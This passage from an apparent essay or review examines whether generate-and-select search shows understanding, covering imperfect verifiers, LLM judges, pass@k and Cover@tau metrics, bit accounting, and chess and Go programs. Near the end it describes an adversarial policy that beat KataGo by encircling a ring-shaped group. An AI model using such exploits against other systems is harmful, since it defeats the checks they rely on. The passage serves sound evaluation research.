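Searching by groups of candidates works only if a test can show whether a group contains the right one. A cheap bicycle lock provides such a test because it gives slightly under tension when a single wheel is right, whereas a password form rejects a password with one wrong letter exactly as it rejects nonsense. Minsky points out that even a selector that can tell better from worse is not enough, because the generator must also be able to produce new candidates that resemble the good ones. In hard problems, a small change often makes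 either no difference or an enormous one.

Another weakness is that building the selector can itself require understanding. A device can recognise cos²x + sin²x = 1 by comparing strings only if it already contains the answer. To recognise that the equation is true, it has to do some trigonometry, or at least try a range of values for x. The economist has a harder problem, since nobody can tell whether a policy would keep unemployment low without either imposing it on a real country or consulting a good model of the economy. Anyone with such a model already understands the economy rather well. So for a problem like this, Ashby's amplifier needs a good deal of understanding in the selector, even if the generator can do without it.

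Something also has to produce the set of possibilities. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence* divides intelligence into drawing appropriate distinctions and choosing well among the resulting options, and notes that Ashby dealt mostly with the choosing. The people who looked for a joke phrase behind the elliptic-curve seeds made their mistake in drawing up the set rather than in choosing from it.

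### The Meno paradox

To select a solution, the solver must recognise it, and an old puzzle suggests that this is impossible. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates and Meno ask how anyone can search for what they do not know. Someone who already knows it has no need to search, and someone who doesn't won't recognise it when they find it. Plato's answer was that the soul has known the truth since before birth, and that learning is recollection.

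The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a less extravagant answer in 1966. He argued that we know more than we can tell. For example, we can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. He thought this *tacit knowing* also resolves the paradox. A scientist who sees a good problem already senses, but cannot state, how things that look unconnected fit together. That sense guides the search and lets the scientist recognise the answer.

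Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, replied that the paradox is easy to defeat without appealing to tacit knowing. Two years later Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, explained how. A searcher needs a way to generate candidates and a test to apply to each one. Simon's example was Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone hoping to refute it can go through these even numbers in order and try every pair of smaller primes for each. The number 8 is not a counterexample, because it is 3 + 5. The searcher knows exactly what they are looking for, an even number above 2 that is not the sum of any two primes, although they have never seen one and there may not be one.

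Simon's answer seems right. The paradox depends on two meanings of "knowing what you are looking for": being able to describe it and already having it. A test provides only the description. Nobody finds it paradoxical to search for lost keys, which the searcher can describe but does not have.

Polanyi's other claim, that something unstated guides the search, is harder to dismiss. Simon thought that rules of thumb guide it, and that the searcher could in principle write them down. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) judge this half of Simon's reply against AI systems built since. AlphaProof, for example, combines a learned generator with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and its successor AlphaProof Nexus has proved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. These systems support Simon's view of the test and the generator. But their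 search is guided by numerical weights learned in training, which nobody can read as rules. Chuma and colleagues conclude that the test has moved the tacit part of discovery into people's choice of which problems to state formally, into the weights, and into the work of making sense of a proof once the checker has accepted it.

A defender of Simon would gain little by replying that anyone can print the weights because, as Chuma and colleagues say, no one can find in the printout the judgment that made the system abandon a particular line of attack. Still, the fact that nobody can put this judgment into words doesn't show that the system understands. The weights could amount to a grasp of how mathematical facts depend on each other, or to a large stock of associations that happen to work. Settling this requires evidence about the generator, which the test doesn't provide.

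### Whether having a test amounts to understanding

A person who can do simple arithmetic can perfectly test any proposed solution to the equation 7x + 12 = 3x + 40 by putting in the number and seeing whether the two sides agree. If they count up from 0, they will find the answer, 7, on the eighth try. If the 40 is then changed to 44, someone who understands the equation can see that x must rise by 1, because the extra 4 on the right has to come from the four more x's on the left. The person with only the test has to start again. They understand very little about equations, even though they will never accept a wrong answer.

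In other problems, most of the understanding goes into the test. A chemist might look for an antibiotic by checking which substances kill bacteria in a dish, but bleach passes that test. It takes some knowledge of how drugs work to see that the test is incomplete and to add that the substance must not harm human cells. Similarly, according to Chuma and colleagues, the mathematicians who used AlphaProof Nexus had to check that the formal statements given to the system meant the same as the original conjectures.

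A solver might be able to do at least three things with a test: apply it, explain why passing it counts as success, and design it. A solver can apply a test with no understanding of the problem, for example by tugging on a bicycle lock to see whether it opens. Explaining or designing the test usually takes more understanding. When a language model's code passes tests that a programmer wrote, the model may not even have applied them, since the computer runs them. If the model wrote good tests itself, that would be some evidence that it understood what the program was for.

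### Selection with an imperfect verifier

Ashby's and Simon's arguments work best when the selector makes no mistakes. Most selectors make some, and these mistakes matter more as the number of candidates grows.

Let p be the per-attempt success rate. Let t be the true-acceptance rate, the probability that the selector accepts a correct candidate, and f the false-acceptance rate, the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A candidate can be correct and accepted, with probability pt, or wrong and accepted, with probability (1 − p)f. Adding these gives the acceptance rate:

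a = pt + (1 − p)f

Suppose that the solver makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted candidates at random, or nothing if the selector rejects them all. The probability that the selector accepts at least one candidate is 1 − (1 − a)^N, and the probability that an accepted candidate is correct is pt/a. Multiplying them gives the probability of success:

P(success) = [1 − (1 − a)^N] × pt/a

Iyengar (2026) proves this formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, assuming that attempts at the same problem are independent. As the number of attempts N grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1, so success levels off at pt/a.

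Here is how the formula works out for a weak generator, with p = 0.01, and a selector that accepts 90% of correct candidates:

| Attempts (N) | Success, f = 0.05 | Success, f = 0.01 | Success, f = 0.001 | At least one correct candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 15.3% | 40.6% | 57.1% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 15.4% | 47.6% | 90.1% | over 99.9% |

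This generator produces 99 wrong candidates for every correct one, so even a false-acceptance rate of 5% lets through more wrong candidates than correct ones. Out of 100 candidates, the selector accepts about five wrong ones and, most of the time, the single correct one. A pick from those it accepts is right about 15% of the time, however many candidates are generated. To raise that ceiling above 50%, the selector has to accept fewer than about 0.9% of wrong candidates.

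Rejecting correct candidates does much less harm. With f at 0.001, halving t lowers the ceiling only from 90% to 82%, although the solver needs nearly twice as many attempts to approach it. For a long search, then, a strict selector that rejects many correct candidates is usually better than a lenient one.

The ceiling also depends on the generator. If p were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the selector with f = 0.05 would have a ceiling of 67%. The same selector can look poor or fairly good depending on the candidates it has to choose from, which is one reason it is hard to divide the credit between generator and selector.

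Problems differ in difficulty, which makes the averages misleading. Iyengar reports that the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

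Selectors also tend to share their mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a subset of that benchmark, fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Adding judges doesn't help much against shared errors, and can do harm. Take a generator with p = 0.1 and judges who each accept 90% of correct answers and 8% of wrong ones. With one judge, the ceiling is 56%. If a majority of three judges decides and their errors are independent, it rises to 86%. Now suppose that one wrong answer in ten is so plausible that each judge accepts it 80% of the time, while no judge ever accepts the other wrong answers. Each judge is as accurate as before, but the ceiling with three judges is 55%, slightly lower than with one. Iyengar proved that extra votes lower the ceiling whenever they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met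 this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Proof checkers and unit tests

A proof checker comes closest to a false-acceptance rate of zero. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic, so a solver can make a million attempts without getting an invalid proof accepted. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't express the intended problem, in which case the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

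The checker is reliable, but it only accepts or rejects a proof, so it cannot distinguish an almost complete one from nonsense. Chuma and colleagues describe how the developers of AlphaProof Nexus therefore added a different kind of selector. Language models compare unfinished proofs in pairs, and the results give each proof an Elo rating, as in chess. These ratings guide the search, but it succeeds only when the checker accepts a proof.

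Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones, are less reliable. For example, a program that is supposed to sort lists of numbers but deletes any number that appears twice will pass if none of the test lists contains a repeated number. Iyengar confirmed, on three sets of programming problems, an earlier finding that unit tests accept a larger share of wrong programs when more capable models write them. Improving the generator therefore raises f as well as p, so the ceiling rises less than it would if f stayed fixed.

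### Models that judge answers

For many questions no checker or set of tests exists, and the obvious substitute is another language model, or the same one. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro produce 200 answers to each question and then judge them itself. For each verdict, the model rewrote the answer as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs and looked for errors. It did this many times per answer, and the answer with the highest share of favorable verdicts won. When the best few scored almost the same but disagreed, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times for each pair. The table sets the results beside those of a single attempt and of a vote, in which the most common of the 200 answers wins:

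| Benchmark | One attempt | Most common of 200 | Best of 200 by self-judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 |
| LiveBench Math | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and AIME has only 15 questions, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. The model is also long out of date. But self-judging did better than voting on all four benchmarks, and on LiveBench Reasoning it got 97 answers right, compared with 75 for voting.

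One AIME problem shows why. The task is to count the triples of non-negative whole numbers a, b and c that add up to 300 and satisfy a further equation. For these triples, the equation holds exactly when at least one of the numbers is 100, which gives 601 triples. Of Gemini's 200 answers, 124 were "1", the result of noticing only the case where all three numbers are 100, and only one was 601. Voting therefore selected 1, but 601 scored 98% on the model's own verdicts, against 76% for the highest-scoring wrong answer and at most 36% for "1".

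The right answer won by a narrower margin than it seems. Suppose that every wrong answer had scored as high as the best-scoring answer with the same result. With one verdict on each answer and a random pick from those accepted, as in the formula, the right answer would have won only about one time in 78. It won because Zhao and colleagues averaged many verdicts and took the top score. Success under that rule depends on how often the highest-scoring answers are right, not on how often accepted answers are right in general.

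This success is better evidence of understanding than an outside checker's approval of the same answer. The model rarely produced the right argument, but it judged that argument better than the ones it usually gave. If Khalifa is right that scientists show understanding by discarding inadequate explanations for good reasons, Gemini showed a little of it here. But the researchers helped by telling it to rewrite the answers and compare them. The pairwise comparisons improved its selections. Without them, self-judging got 457 MATH problems right, fewer than voting did. Zhao and colleagues also found that leading models of the time were remarkably poor at checking answers without such help.

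On questions where at least one candidate answer was correct, Zhao and colleagues found that judging became more accurate as the number of candidates rose, even though there were more wrong answers to reject. They attribute this to larger pools being more likely to include a correct answer with clear and complete reasoning, which is easier to recognise as correct.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as both generators and judges on 12 benchmarks to see more broadly what makes a model a good judge. Judges recognised correct answers less often on harder problems, which means a lower t. Stronger generators' mistakes were harder to detect, so f rises as generators improve, much as Iyengar found for unit tests. Models that solved more problems themselves were generally better judges, but mainly on problems of medium difficulty. In some conditions,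 including very hard problems with strong generators, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

Selection can hide differences between generators. In one comparison, selection by a judge removed about three-quarters of the gap between Google's Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B. Someone who saw only the selected answers would think the two models much closer in ability than they are.

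### People as selectors

When a person chooses, there may be no explicit test. Rybin selected very little and mostly just told ChatGPT to keep going.

Researchers in computational creativity build programs that write poems, paint or compose music, and they have long debated how much a program's output owes to the person who picks the best of it. They tend to dismiss some programs as "mere generation". In a 2016 paper, Dan Ventura pointed out that nobody had properly defined the term. He described a series of imaginary programs, from one that produces random output to others that copy existing works, generalise from them and filter their own results. He concluded that asking whether a program exceeds mere generation is probably no longer useful to the field.

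When the issue is understanding, the question may be less outdated than Ventura thought. Suppose one program writes 1,000 haiku and a person picks the best ten. A second program also writes 1,000, but ranks them itself and shows only its top ten. Readers might enjoy both sets equally, but only the second program has given any sign that it can tell a good haiku from a bad one. That sign is weak if the program used a crude rule, such as preferring poems that mention the moon.

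Simon Colton and Geraint Wiggins suggested in 2012 that researchers report a "curation coefficient", roughly the share of a program's output that a person would be happy to present to others. For the haiku that a person picked, it might be 1%. This number would be useful for language models too. But in the formula it is the acceptance rate a, not the success rate p, so it depends on the curator as well as the program, and a more lenient curator can raise it even if the poems are no better.

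For a mathematical proof, we can separate the two by checking how many of the accepted candidates are correct. For a haiku, there may be no standard of correctness to check against, so t and f may have no clear meaning. The best substitute is probably to ask several curators to choose independently, without knowing where the poems came from, and see whether they pick the same ones. All of this requires access to the rejected poems. A reader who sees only the ten published haiku cannot work out the coefficient, because the curator might have thrown away 990 others or none.

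## The number of attempts: how much search alone can explain

Ten good haiku are more impressive from a program that wrote only ten than from one that wrote 1,000. A weak generator with a reliable selector will eventually succeed, as long as it has some chance on each attempt. So before crediting the generator with any knowledge, it makes sense to work out how much of its success the number of attempts alone could explain. For problems with a definite right answer, this takes only basic probability.

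### Pass@k

If a solver succeeds on one attempt with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A solver that is right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in about 460.

Evaluators don't know p and have to estimate it. The obvious method is to make n attempts, count the number c that succeed, and put c/n into the formula. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, show that this is biased. On average it comes out too low. Their alternative is to take every possible set of k attempts from the n, and work out what share of these sets contains at least one success:

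estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose one of 200 programs passes its tests. Half of all sets of 100 include that program, so the estimate of pass@100 is 50%, whereas the obvious method gives 39%. The new estimate is unbiased because any k of the independent attempts are statistically equivalent to a fresh run of k.

Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with 100. The 70.2% assumes a selector that can run the tests. A fine-tuned version of the model solved 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% with 100, but only 44.5% when the selector had to choose from the 100 by picking the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. Pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts, therefore measures what a generator can achieve when a selector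 can test its programs, which may be far more than it can achieve alone.

The best temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's outputs are, also depends on the number of attempts, k. For one version of Codex, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. A high pass@100 can therefore come from a model whose users have deliberately made each attempt less reliable.

### What the coverage curves showed

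The best-known measurements are in Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, whose title alludes to the monkeys that would eventually type out Shakespeare. They let models make up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and measured *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved:

| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, repairing real software (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
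| Gemma-2B, competitive programming (CodeContests) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| All eight Pythia models, competitive programming (CodeContests) | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

These models are long out of date, but the results are still useful as history. The best system limited to one attempt at the time repaired 43% of the software faults, and a much weaker model did better with 250 attempts.

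The two Pythia rows are the most interesting for the question of understanding. Many answers in MATH are small whole numbers, so a model that had learned little more than what answers usually look like would guess some of them correctly in 10,000 tries. It could not guess a working program in the same way. Brown and colleagues suggest instead that Pythia scored zero on the programming problems because its training included relatively little code. Both explanations may be right.

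But a model with a low success rate isn't necessarily guessing. Brown and colleagues read 105 pieces of reasoning that had led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to the official answer on grade-school problems. They judged 96 sound and six unsound, and the other three belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong. Even on problems that the model solved in at most 10% of attempts, 11 of the 12 pieces they could judge were sound. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 50 times as many parameters as Pythia-160M, and its problems were easier, so this result doesn't settle whether Pythia was guessing.

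Later work mostly reinterpreted the curves. Coverage often rose by a similar amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold, even though the formula makes the failure rate on any single problem shrink exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traced the slow rise to differences between problems. If a model has a 50% chance per attempt on every problem, seven attempts bring coverage above 99%. If its chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average is still 50%, but the unsolved share after k attempts falls only as 1/(k + 1), so reaching 99% takes 99 attempts. By then, nearly all the remaining failures come from the few problems on which the model has almost no chance. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that coverage follows a power law of this kind only if enough problems have success rates close to zero.

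The share of problems solved at least once can keep rising with more attempts even though the model's chance of solving each problem stays the same, because harder problems tend to take more attempts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this on a small Llama model that had made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems in each of five sessions. Its success rate on a given problem varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%. On the other 43% of problems, the model produced the right answer at least once, but voting did not select it.

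### When guessing is enough

The number of possible answers determines how high a pass@k score random guessing can reach. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that every answer in the American mathematics competition AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picks one of these at random has a 0.1% chance of being right. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solves 1 − 0.999^1024, or 64%, of the problems on average without reading the questions. A program that counts up from 0 solves every problem within 1,000 attempts.

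One way to correct for this is to assume that a solver knows the answers to a share K of the problems and guesses blindly on the rest. If each guess succeeds at chance rate c, the expected score is K + (1 − K)c. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) uses this model for multiple-choice tests. Under this model, a score of 70% with four options per question implies the solver knew 60% of the answers and guessed another 10% correctly, so one in seven of the correct answers was luck.

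The same correction works for repeated attempts if c is the guesser's pass@k. With one attempt at each AIME problem, luck hardly matters, and a score of 70% implies that the model knows the answers to almost 70% of the problems. With 1,024 attempts, c is 64%, and the same score implies that it knows only about 16%. This is only a rough guide, because real models don't guess evenly across all thousand possible answers. But it shows how a benchmark that is hard to pass by guessing once can become much easier to pass with many guesses. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) treats a benchmark as moderately vulnerable once guessing passes at least 10% of the time. AIME is far below that level with one attempt and crosses it at 106 attempts.

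This became important in a dispute about a common kind of training that rewards a model for answers a checker accepts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better than the original ones with one attempt per problem but worse with many. On one mathematics benchmark, the original model led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts. They concluded that the original models could already solve the problems and that training had only made them succeed more often.

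To check whether the original models were getting lucky, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes. The original model had produced sound reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and on five of the six AIME problems they could judge. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) were not persuaded. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they counted an attempt as successful only if another language model judged the reasoning correct as well as the answer. By this measure, a trained model outperformed the original at every k up to 1,024.

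Luck probably explains part of the original models' advantage in mathematics, but can't easily explain all of it. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where they consider it nearly impossible to pass every unit test by guessing. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes the trained models' losses mainly to problems that the original model rarely solved but could solve with 256 attempts. On such problems, a model may have a real ability that it rarely uses.

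Blind guessing has no realistic chance of producing a long formal proof. There are 2^1200 strings of 200 characters from a 64-character alphabet. Even if 2^1000 of them were valid proofs of the theorem, which is a very generous assumption, a random string would succeed only once in 2^200 tries. A computer that had tested a billion strings a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 2^89. If a proof checker accepts a proof like this after 10,000 attempts, the generator may have copied it but cannot have found it by blind guessing.

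### Requiring more than one success

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that is harder to do well on by lucky guessing. *Cover@tau* is the share of problems on which at least a proportion tau of a model's attempts are correct. For a problem to count towards Cover@0.8, the model must solve it on at least 80% of attempts, compared with 20% for Cover@0.2.

If model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem, and model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, both score 50% with one attempt. With ten attempts, A has a 99.9% chance of solving each problem at least once, while B still solves only half. But Cover@0.8, the share of problems a model solves in at least 80% of attempts, is 0% for A and 50% for B. A is therefore better only if the user has a good selector to pick out its correct answers, since B can be relied on for half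 of the problems without one.

Dragoi and colleagues also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@tau over all values of tau, with weights k(1 − tau)^(k − 1). For k = 1, every value of tau counts equally. For k = 1,000, more than 99% of the weight falls on values of tau below 0.005. A model's pass@1,000 therefore depends almost entirely on how many problems it can solve at least once in a few hundred tries.

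In one of their tests, the answers to a set of probability problems took only 30 different values. An untrained version of the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, meaning one without the extra training that they were studying, reached a pass@k of 100% at 8,192 attempts. A random guesser who knew the 30 values would have had a 97% chance on each problem after just 100. They then compared versions of the model on calculus problems, where each version had gone through a different training method:

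| Version | One attempt | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| GSPO | 56.1% | 57.7% | 48.0% |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 44.0% | 51.7% | 34.0% |

GRPO ranks first on the first two measures but third on the last, almost eight points behind KL-Cov. On a second benchmark, the version without extra training solved 14.9% of the problems at least one time in five, but only 1.1% at least four times in five.

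Cover@tau measures reliability well, but a fixed threshold is a poor test for luck. A threshold of 0.2 excludes someone guessing among 30 answers, who is right about 3% of the time, but not someone guessing between two. It also excludes a model that finds a valid 200-character proof once in 10,000 attempts, although blind guessing would almost certainly never have found it. A better test is to compare the success rate with the chance rate. In the proof example, the success rate is around 10^56 times higher, so the comparison needs a different scale.

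### The accounting in bits

Ashby measured selection in bits, with each bit doubling the chance of picking the right answer. A selector can choose an answer only if the generator has produced it, and the chance that an answer appears at least once in N attempts is at most N times its chance in one attempt. This means a single selection among N candidates can make any given answer at most N times as likely, so it contributes at most log₂ N bits. This limit is about 10 bits for 1,000 candidates, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion.

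On average the limit is slightly lower. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that choosing the best of n outputs changes the distribution of a model's answers by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n in natural units of information. For a million candidates, this is 18.5 bits. In *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012), the biologist Steven Frank uses the same kind of quantity to measure how much information a population gains when selection changes the frequencies of its types.

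Now suppose a system finds the 200-character proof after a million attempts. A blind guess would succeed once in 2^200 tries, so the success needed 200 bits. The search can account for about 20 of them. The other 180 or so must have come from the generator, which was already far more likely than a blind guess to produce a valid proof. Luck could account for only a few of those 180 bits. If the generator had supplied only 170, a million attempts would have had less than one chance in 1,000 of finding a proof.

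On AIME, by contrast, search alone can explain a success, because picking one answer out of a thousand takes about 10 bits and selecting among 1,024 attempts can supply all of them. Selecting among the 250 attempts that DeepSeek's model made at repairing software supplies at most 8 bits. Random typing would practically never repair a program, so those successes depended mostly on the generator, even though repeated attempts more than tripled its score.

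These figures apply to one selection among finished candidates. If the selector gives feedback during the search, the search can contribute more. Someone who opens a four-wheel bicycle lock by feeling for the right position of each wheel finds one code out of 10,000 (13.3 bits) in at most forty checks. Choosing once among forty complete codes would supply only 5.3 bits. Each yes-or-no check can supply up to one bit if the solver uses the result to decide what to try next.

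The accounting has two more serious limits. One is that it depends on what counts as a blind guess. For example, a map of the Jacobian counterexample's degree has 360 coefficients, and with 16 possible values for each, picking out a particular map takes 1,440 bits. Picking it out from maps with the right symmetry and the right 16 terms takes only 64. Other counterexamples exist, which lowers both figures, but the gap between them remains very large. Most of the credit belongs to whoever or whatever chose the symmetric family, and an assessor who starts from that family will miss it. A generator that has learned only the grammar of a proof language likewise gets many bits of credit against random typing, but none against a baseline that always writes grammatical text.

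The other limit is that the bits may come from text that the generator has memorised. A model that has seen the proof during training can reproduce it at the first attempt, and the calculation will credit it with all 200 bits. This is a practical concern. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote their 164 problems by hand because public code already contained solutions to many existing ones, and Dragoi and colleagues chose computer-generated problems for a similar reason. The accounting can therefore rule out search as a sufficient explanation of a success, but it can't tell whether the remainder is understanding or a good memory. (Bayes factors, which compare how well rival hypotheses predict the success, are a better tool for that.)

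### Search and knowledge as substitutes

If the total number of bits is fixed, a solver that knows more needs to search less. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made this the centre of their theory of intelligence in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They held that people and computers solve problems by search, generating possible solutions and changing them until one works. Because the possibilities multiply with every step, Newell and Simon thought the task of intelligence was to avert "the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". Someone who solves a linear equation by rearranging it instead of trying numbers goes straight to the answer, and nobody would think them less intelligent for searching less.

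On this view, a large number of attempts is usually a sign of missing knowledge, unless the problem is so hard that even a knowledgeable solver has to search. A mathematician who tries fifty approaches to a famous conjecture may know far more than a student who solves an exercise on the first attempt. The number of attempts is therefore informative only when compared with the number a less knowledgeable solver would have needed for the same problem.

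In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell described a trade-off between preparation, the knowledge a solver has stored in advance and can use immediately, and deliberation, the search it carries out once it faces the problem. Different mixtures of the two can produce equally good performance. In Newell's chess example, a human master considers perhaps a hundred positions before a move but recognises tens of thousands of familiar patterns, whereas Hitech, a 1980s chess machine, had much less stored knowledge and examined millions of positions.

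### Chess with and without search

Later chess programs came to rely much more on preparation. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaZero examined about 60,000 a second in its 2018 match against Stockfish, which examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost six. It had prepared by playing 44 million games against itself, which trained a neural network to judge positions and suggest promising moves. Deep Blue also used knowledge to guide its search, since it scored positions using thousands of features that its builders had designed.

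Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a program could play chess with almost no search. They had Stockfish 16 evaluate 15.3 billion moves from human games and trained a neural network to predict its evaluations. During a game, the network scores each legal move once, without following any line of play, and the program makes the move with the highest score. The program reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorized positions can't explain the puzzle score, because only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

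They also ran a tournament in which other programs played both with and without search. The Elo ratings below compare the programs only with one another. A 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91% for the stronger player.

| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | not tested |
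| Stockfish 16 (50 milliseconds per legal move) | not tested | 2711 |

Search added more than 400 points to both programs that played with and without it. But Leela without search was almost as strong as AlphaZero with it, so better preparation made up for nearly all the benefit of the 400 simulations that AlphaZero ran before each move. This illustrates the exchange between preparation and search that Newell described, although Ruoss and colleagues warn that the programs differ in other ways, such as whether they receive the game's earlier moves as input.

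The description "without search" needs some qualification. Scoring about 30 legal moves and playing the best is itself a small case of generate-and-select, equivalent to about 5 bits of selection. Stockfish spent the equivalent of 8,864 days producing the evaluations used for training, so a great deal of search took place before the first game. The network may also look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues examined one of Leela's networks and found that, in selected positions, they could often identify the best move two turns ahead from its internal activity.

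De Regt's criterion for understanding requires seeing in outline what follows before calculating. By that criterion, a network that judges an unfamiliar position at a glance has a better claim to understand chess than Deep Blue. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes a network that recognised a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break, and found the only move that secured the draw. Ruoss and colleagues say that networks of this kind play better than their own networks of similar size and use less computation.

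Ruoss and colleagues' own network sometimes failed to win from overwhelmingly won positions. It gave many moves the same top score in these positions, so it could start one winning plan and then switch to another without finishing either. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. The network could identify winning moves but not how one move had to follow from another, and understanding requires a grasp of that connection.

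### AlphaGo and insight

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. In *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Marta Halina asks whether AlphaGo solved problems creatively by the standards of comparative psychology, the study of how different species think. Researchers in that field contrast insight with trial and error. A chimpanzee shows insight if it works out in its head how to stack boxes to reach a banana and then stacks them that way, rather than piling them up at random until it succeeds.

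AlphaGo also tries out moves before making them. Its networks suggest moves and evaluate positions, and Monte Carlo tree search uses them to explore how the game might continue. Halina argues that this counts as mental scenario building, one important part of creative problem solving. AlphaGo lacks another part, domain generality, because it can't apply what it has learned outside Go. If Halina is right about scenario building, generate-and-select is compatible with insight. An insightful solver may also produce and discard many candidates internally, so that an observer sees only the final choice.

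One objection is that AlphaGo did not develop this ability for itself. The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out in 2018 that DeepMind's engineers had built in both the tree search and the rules of the game. The tree search seems less serious, since animals also inherit much of their capacity to plan. The rules matter more, because a chimpanzee has to predict how boxes will behave, whereas AlphaGo could calculate exactly what the board would look like after any move. DeepMind later removed this advantage in MuZero, which learned its own model of what its moves would lead to and played Go, chess and shogi about as well as AlphaZero. The same method could therefore learn several games, although a network trained on one still couldn't play another.

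Whether a computer's internal search is just trial and error depends on how much the trials contribute. AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of its second game against Lee, surprised the professional commentators. Its designers reported that the program had put the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. A player choosing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would have been about 30 times more likely to pick it. The program's knowledge of human play was therefore about 5 bits worse than random choice for finding this move. AlphaGo chose it because of its search and its learned judgment of the positions that would follow, so this was a good deal more than blind trial and error.

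The strongest evidence that such programs do not fully understand Go came later. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a program similar in design to AlphaZero. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, mostly by surrounding a large ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo failed to defend in time. Human experts could then win the same way without a computer's help. KataGo's search did not prevent these losses because the network guiding it evaluated those positions wrongly. A player who understood why a group of stones lives or dies would have noticed the danger whatever the group's shape.

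## Retention: when selection leaves knowledge behind

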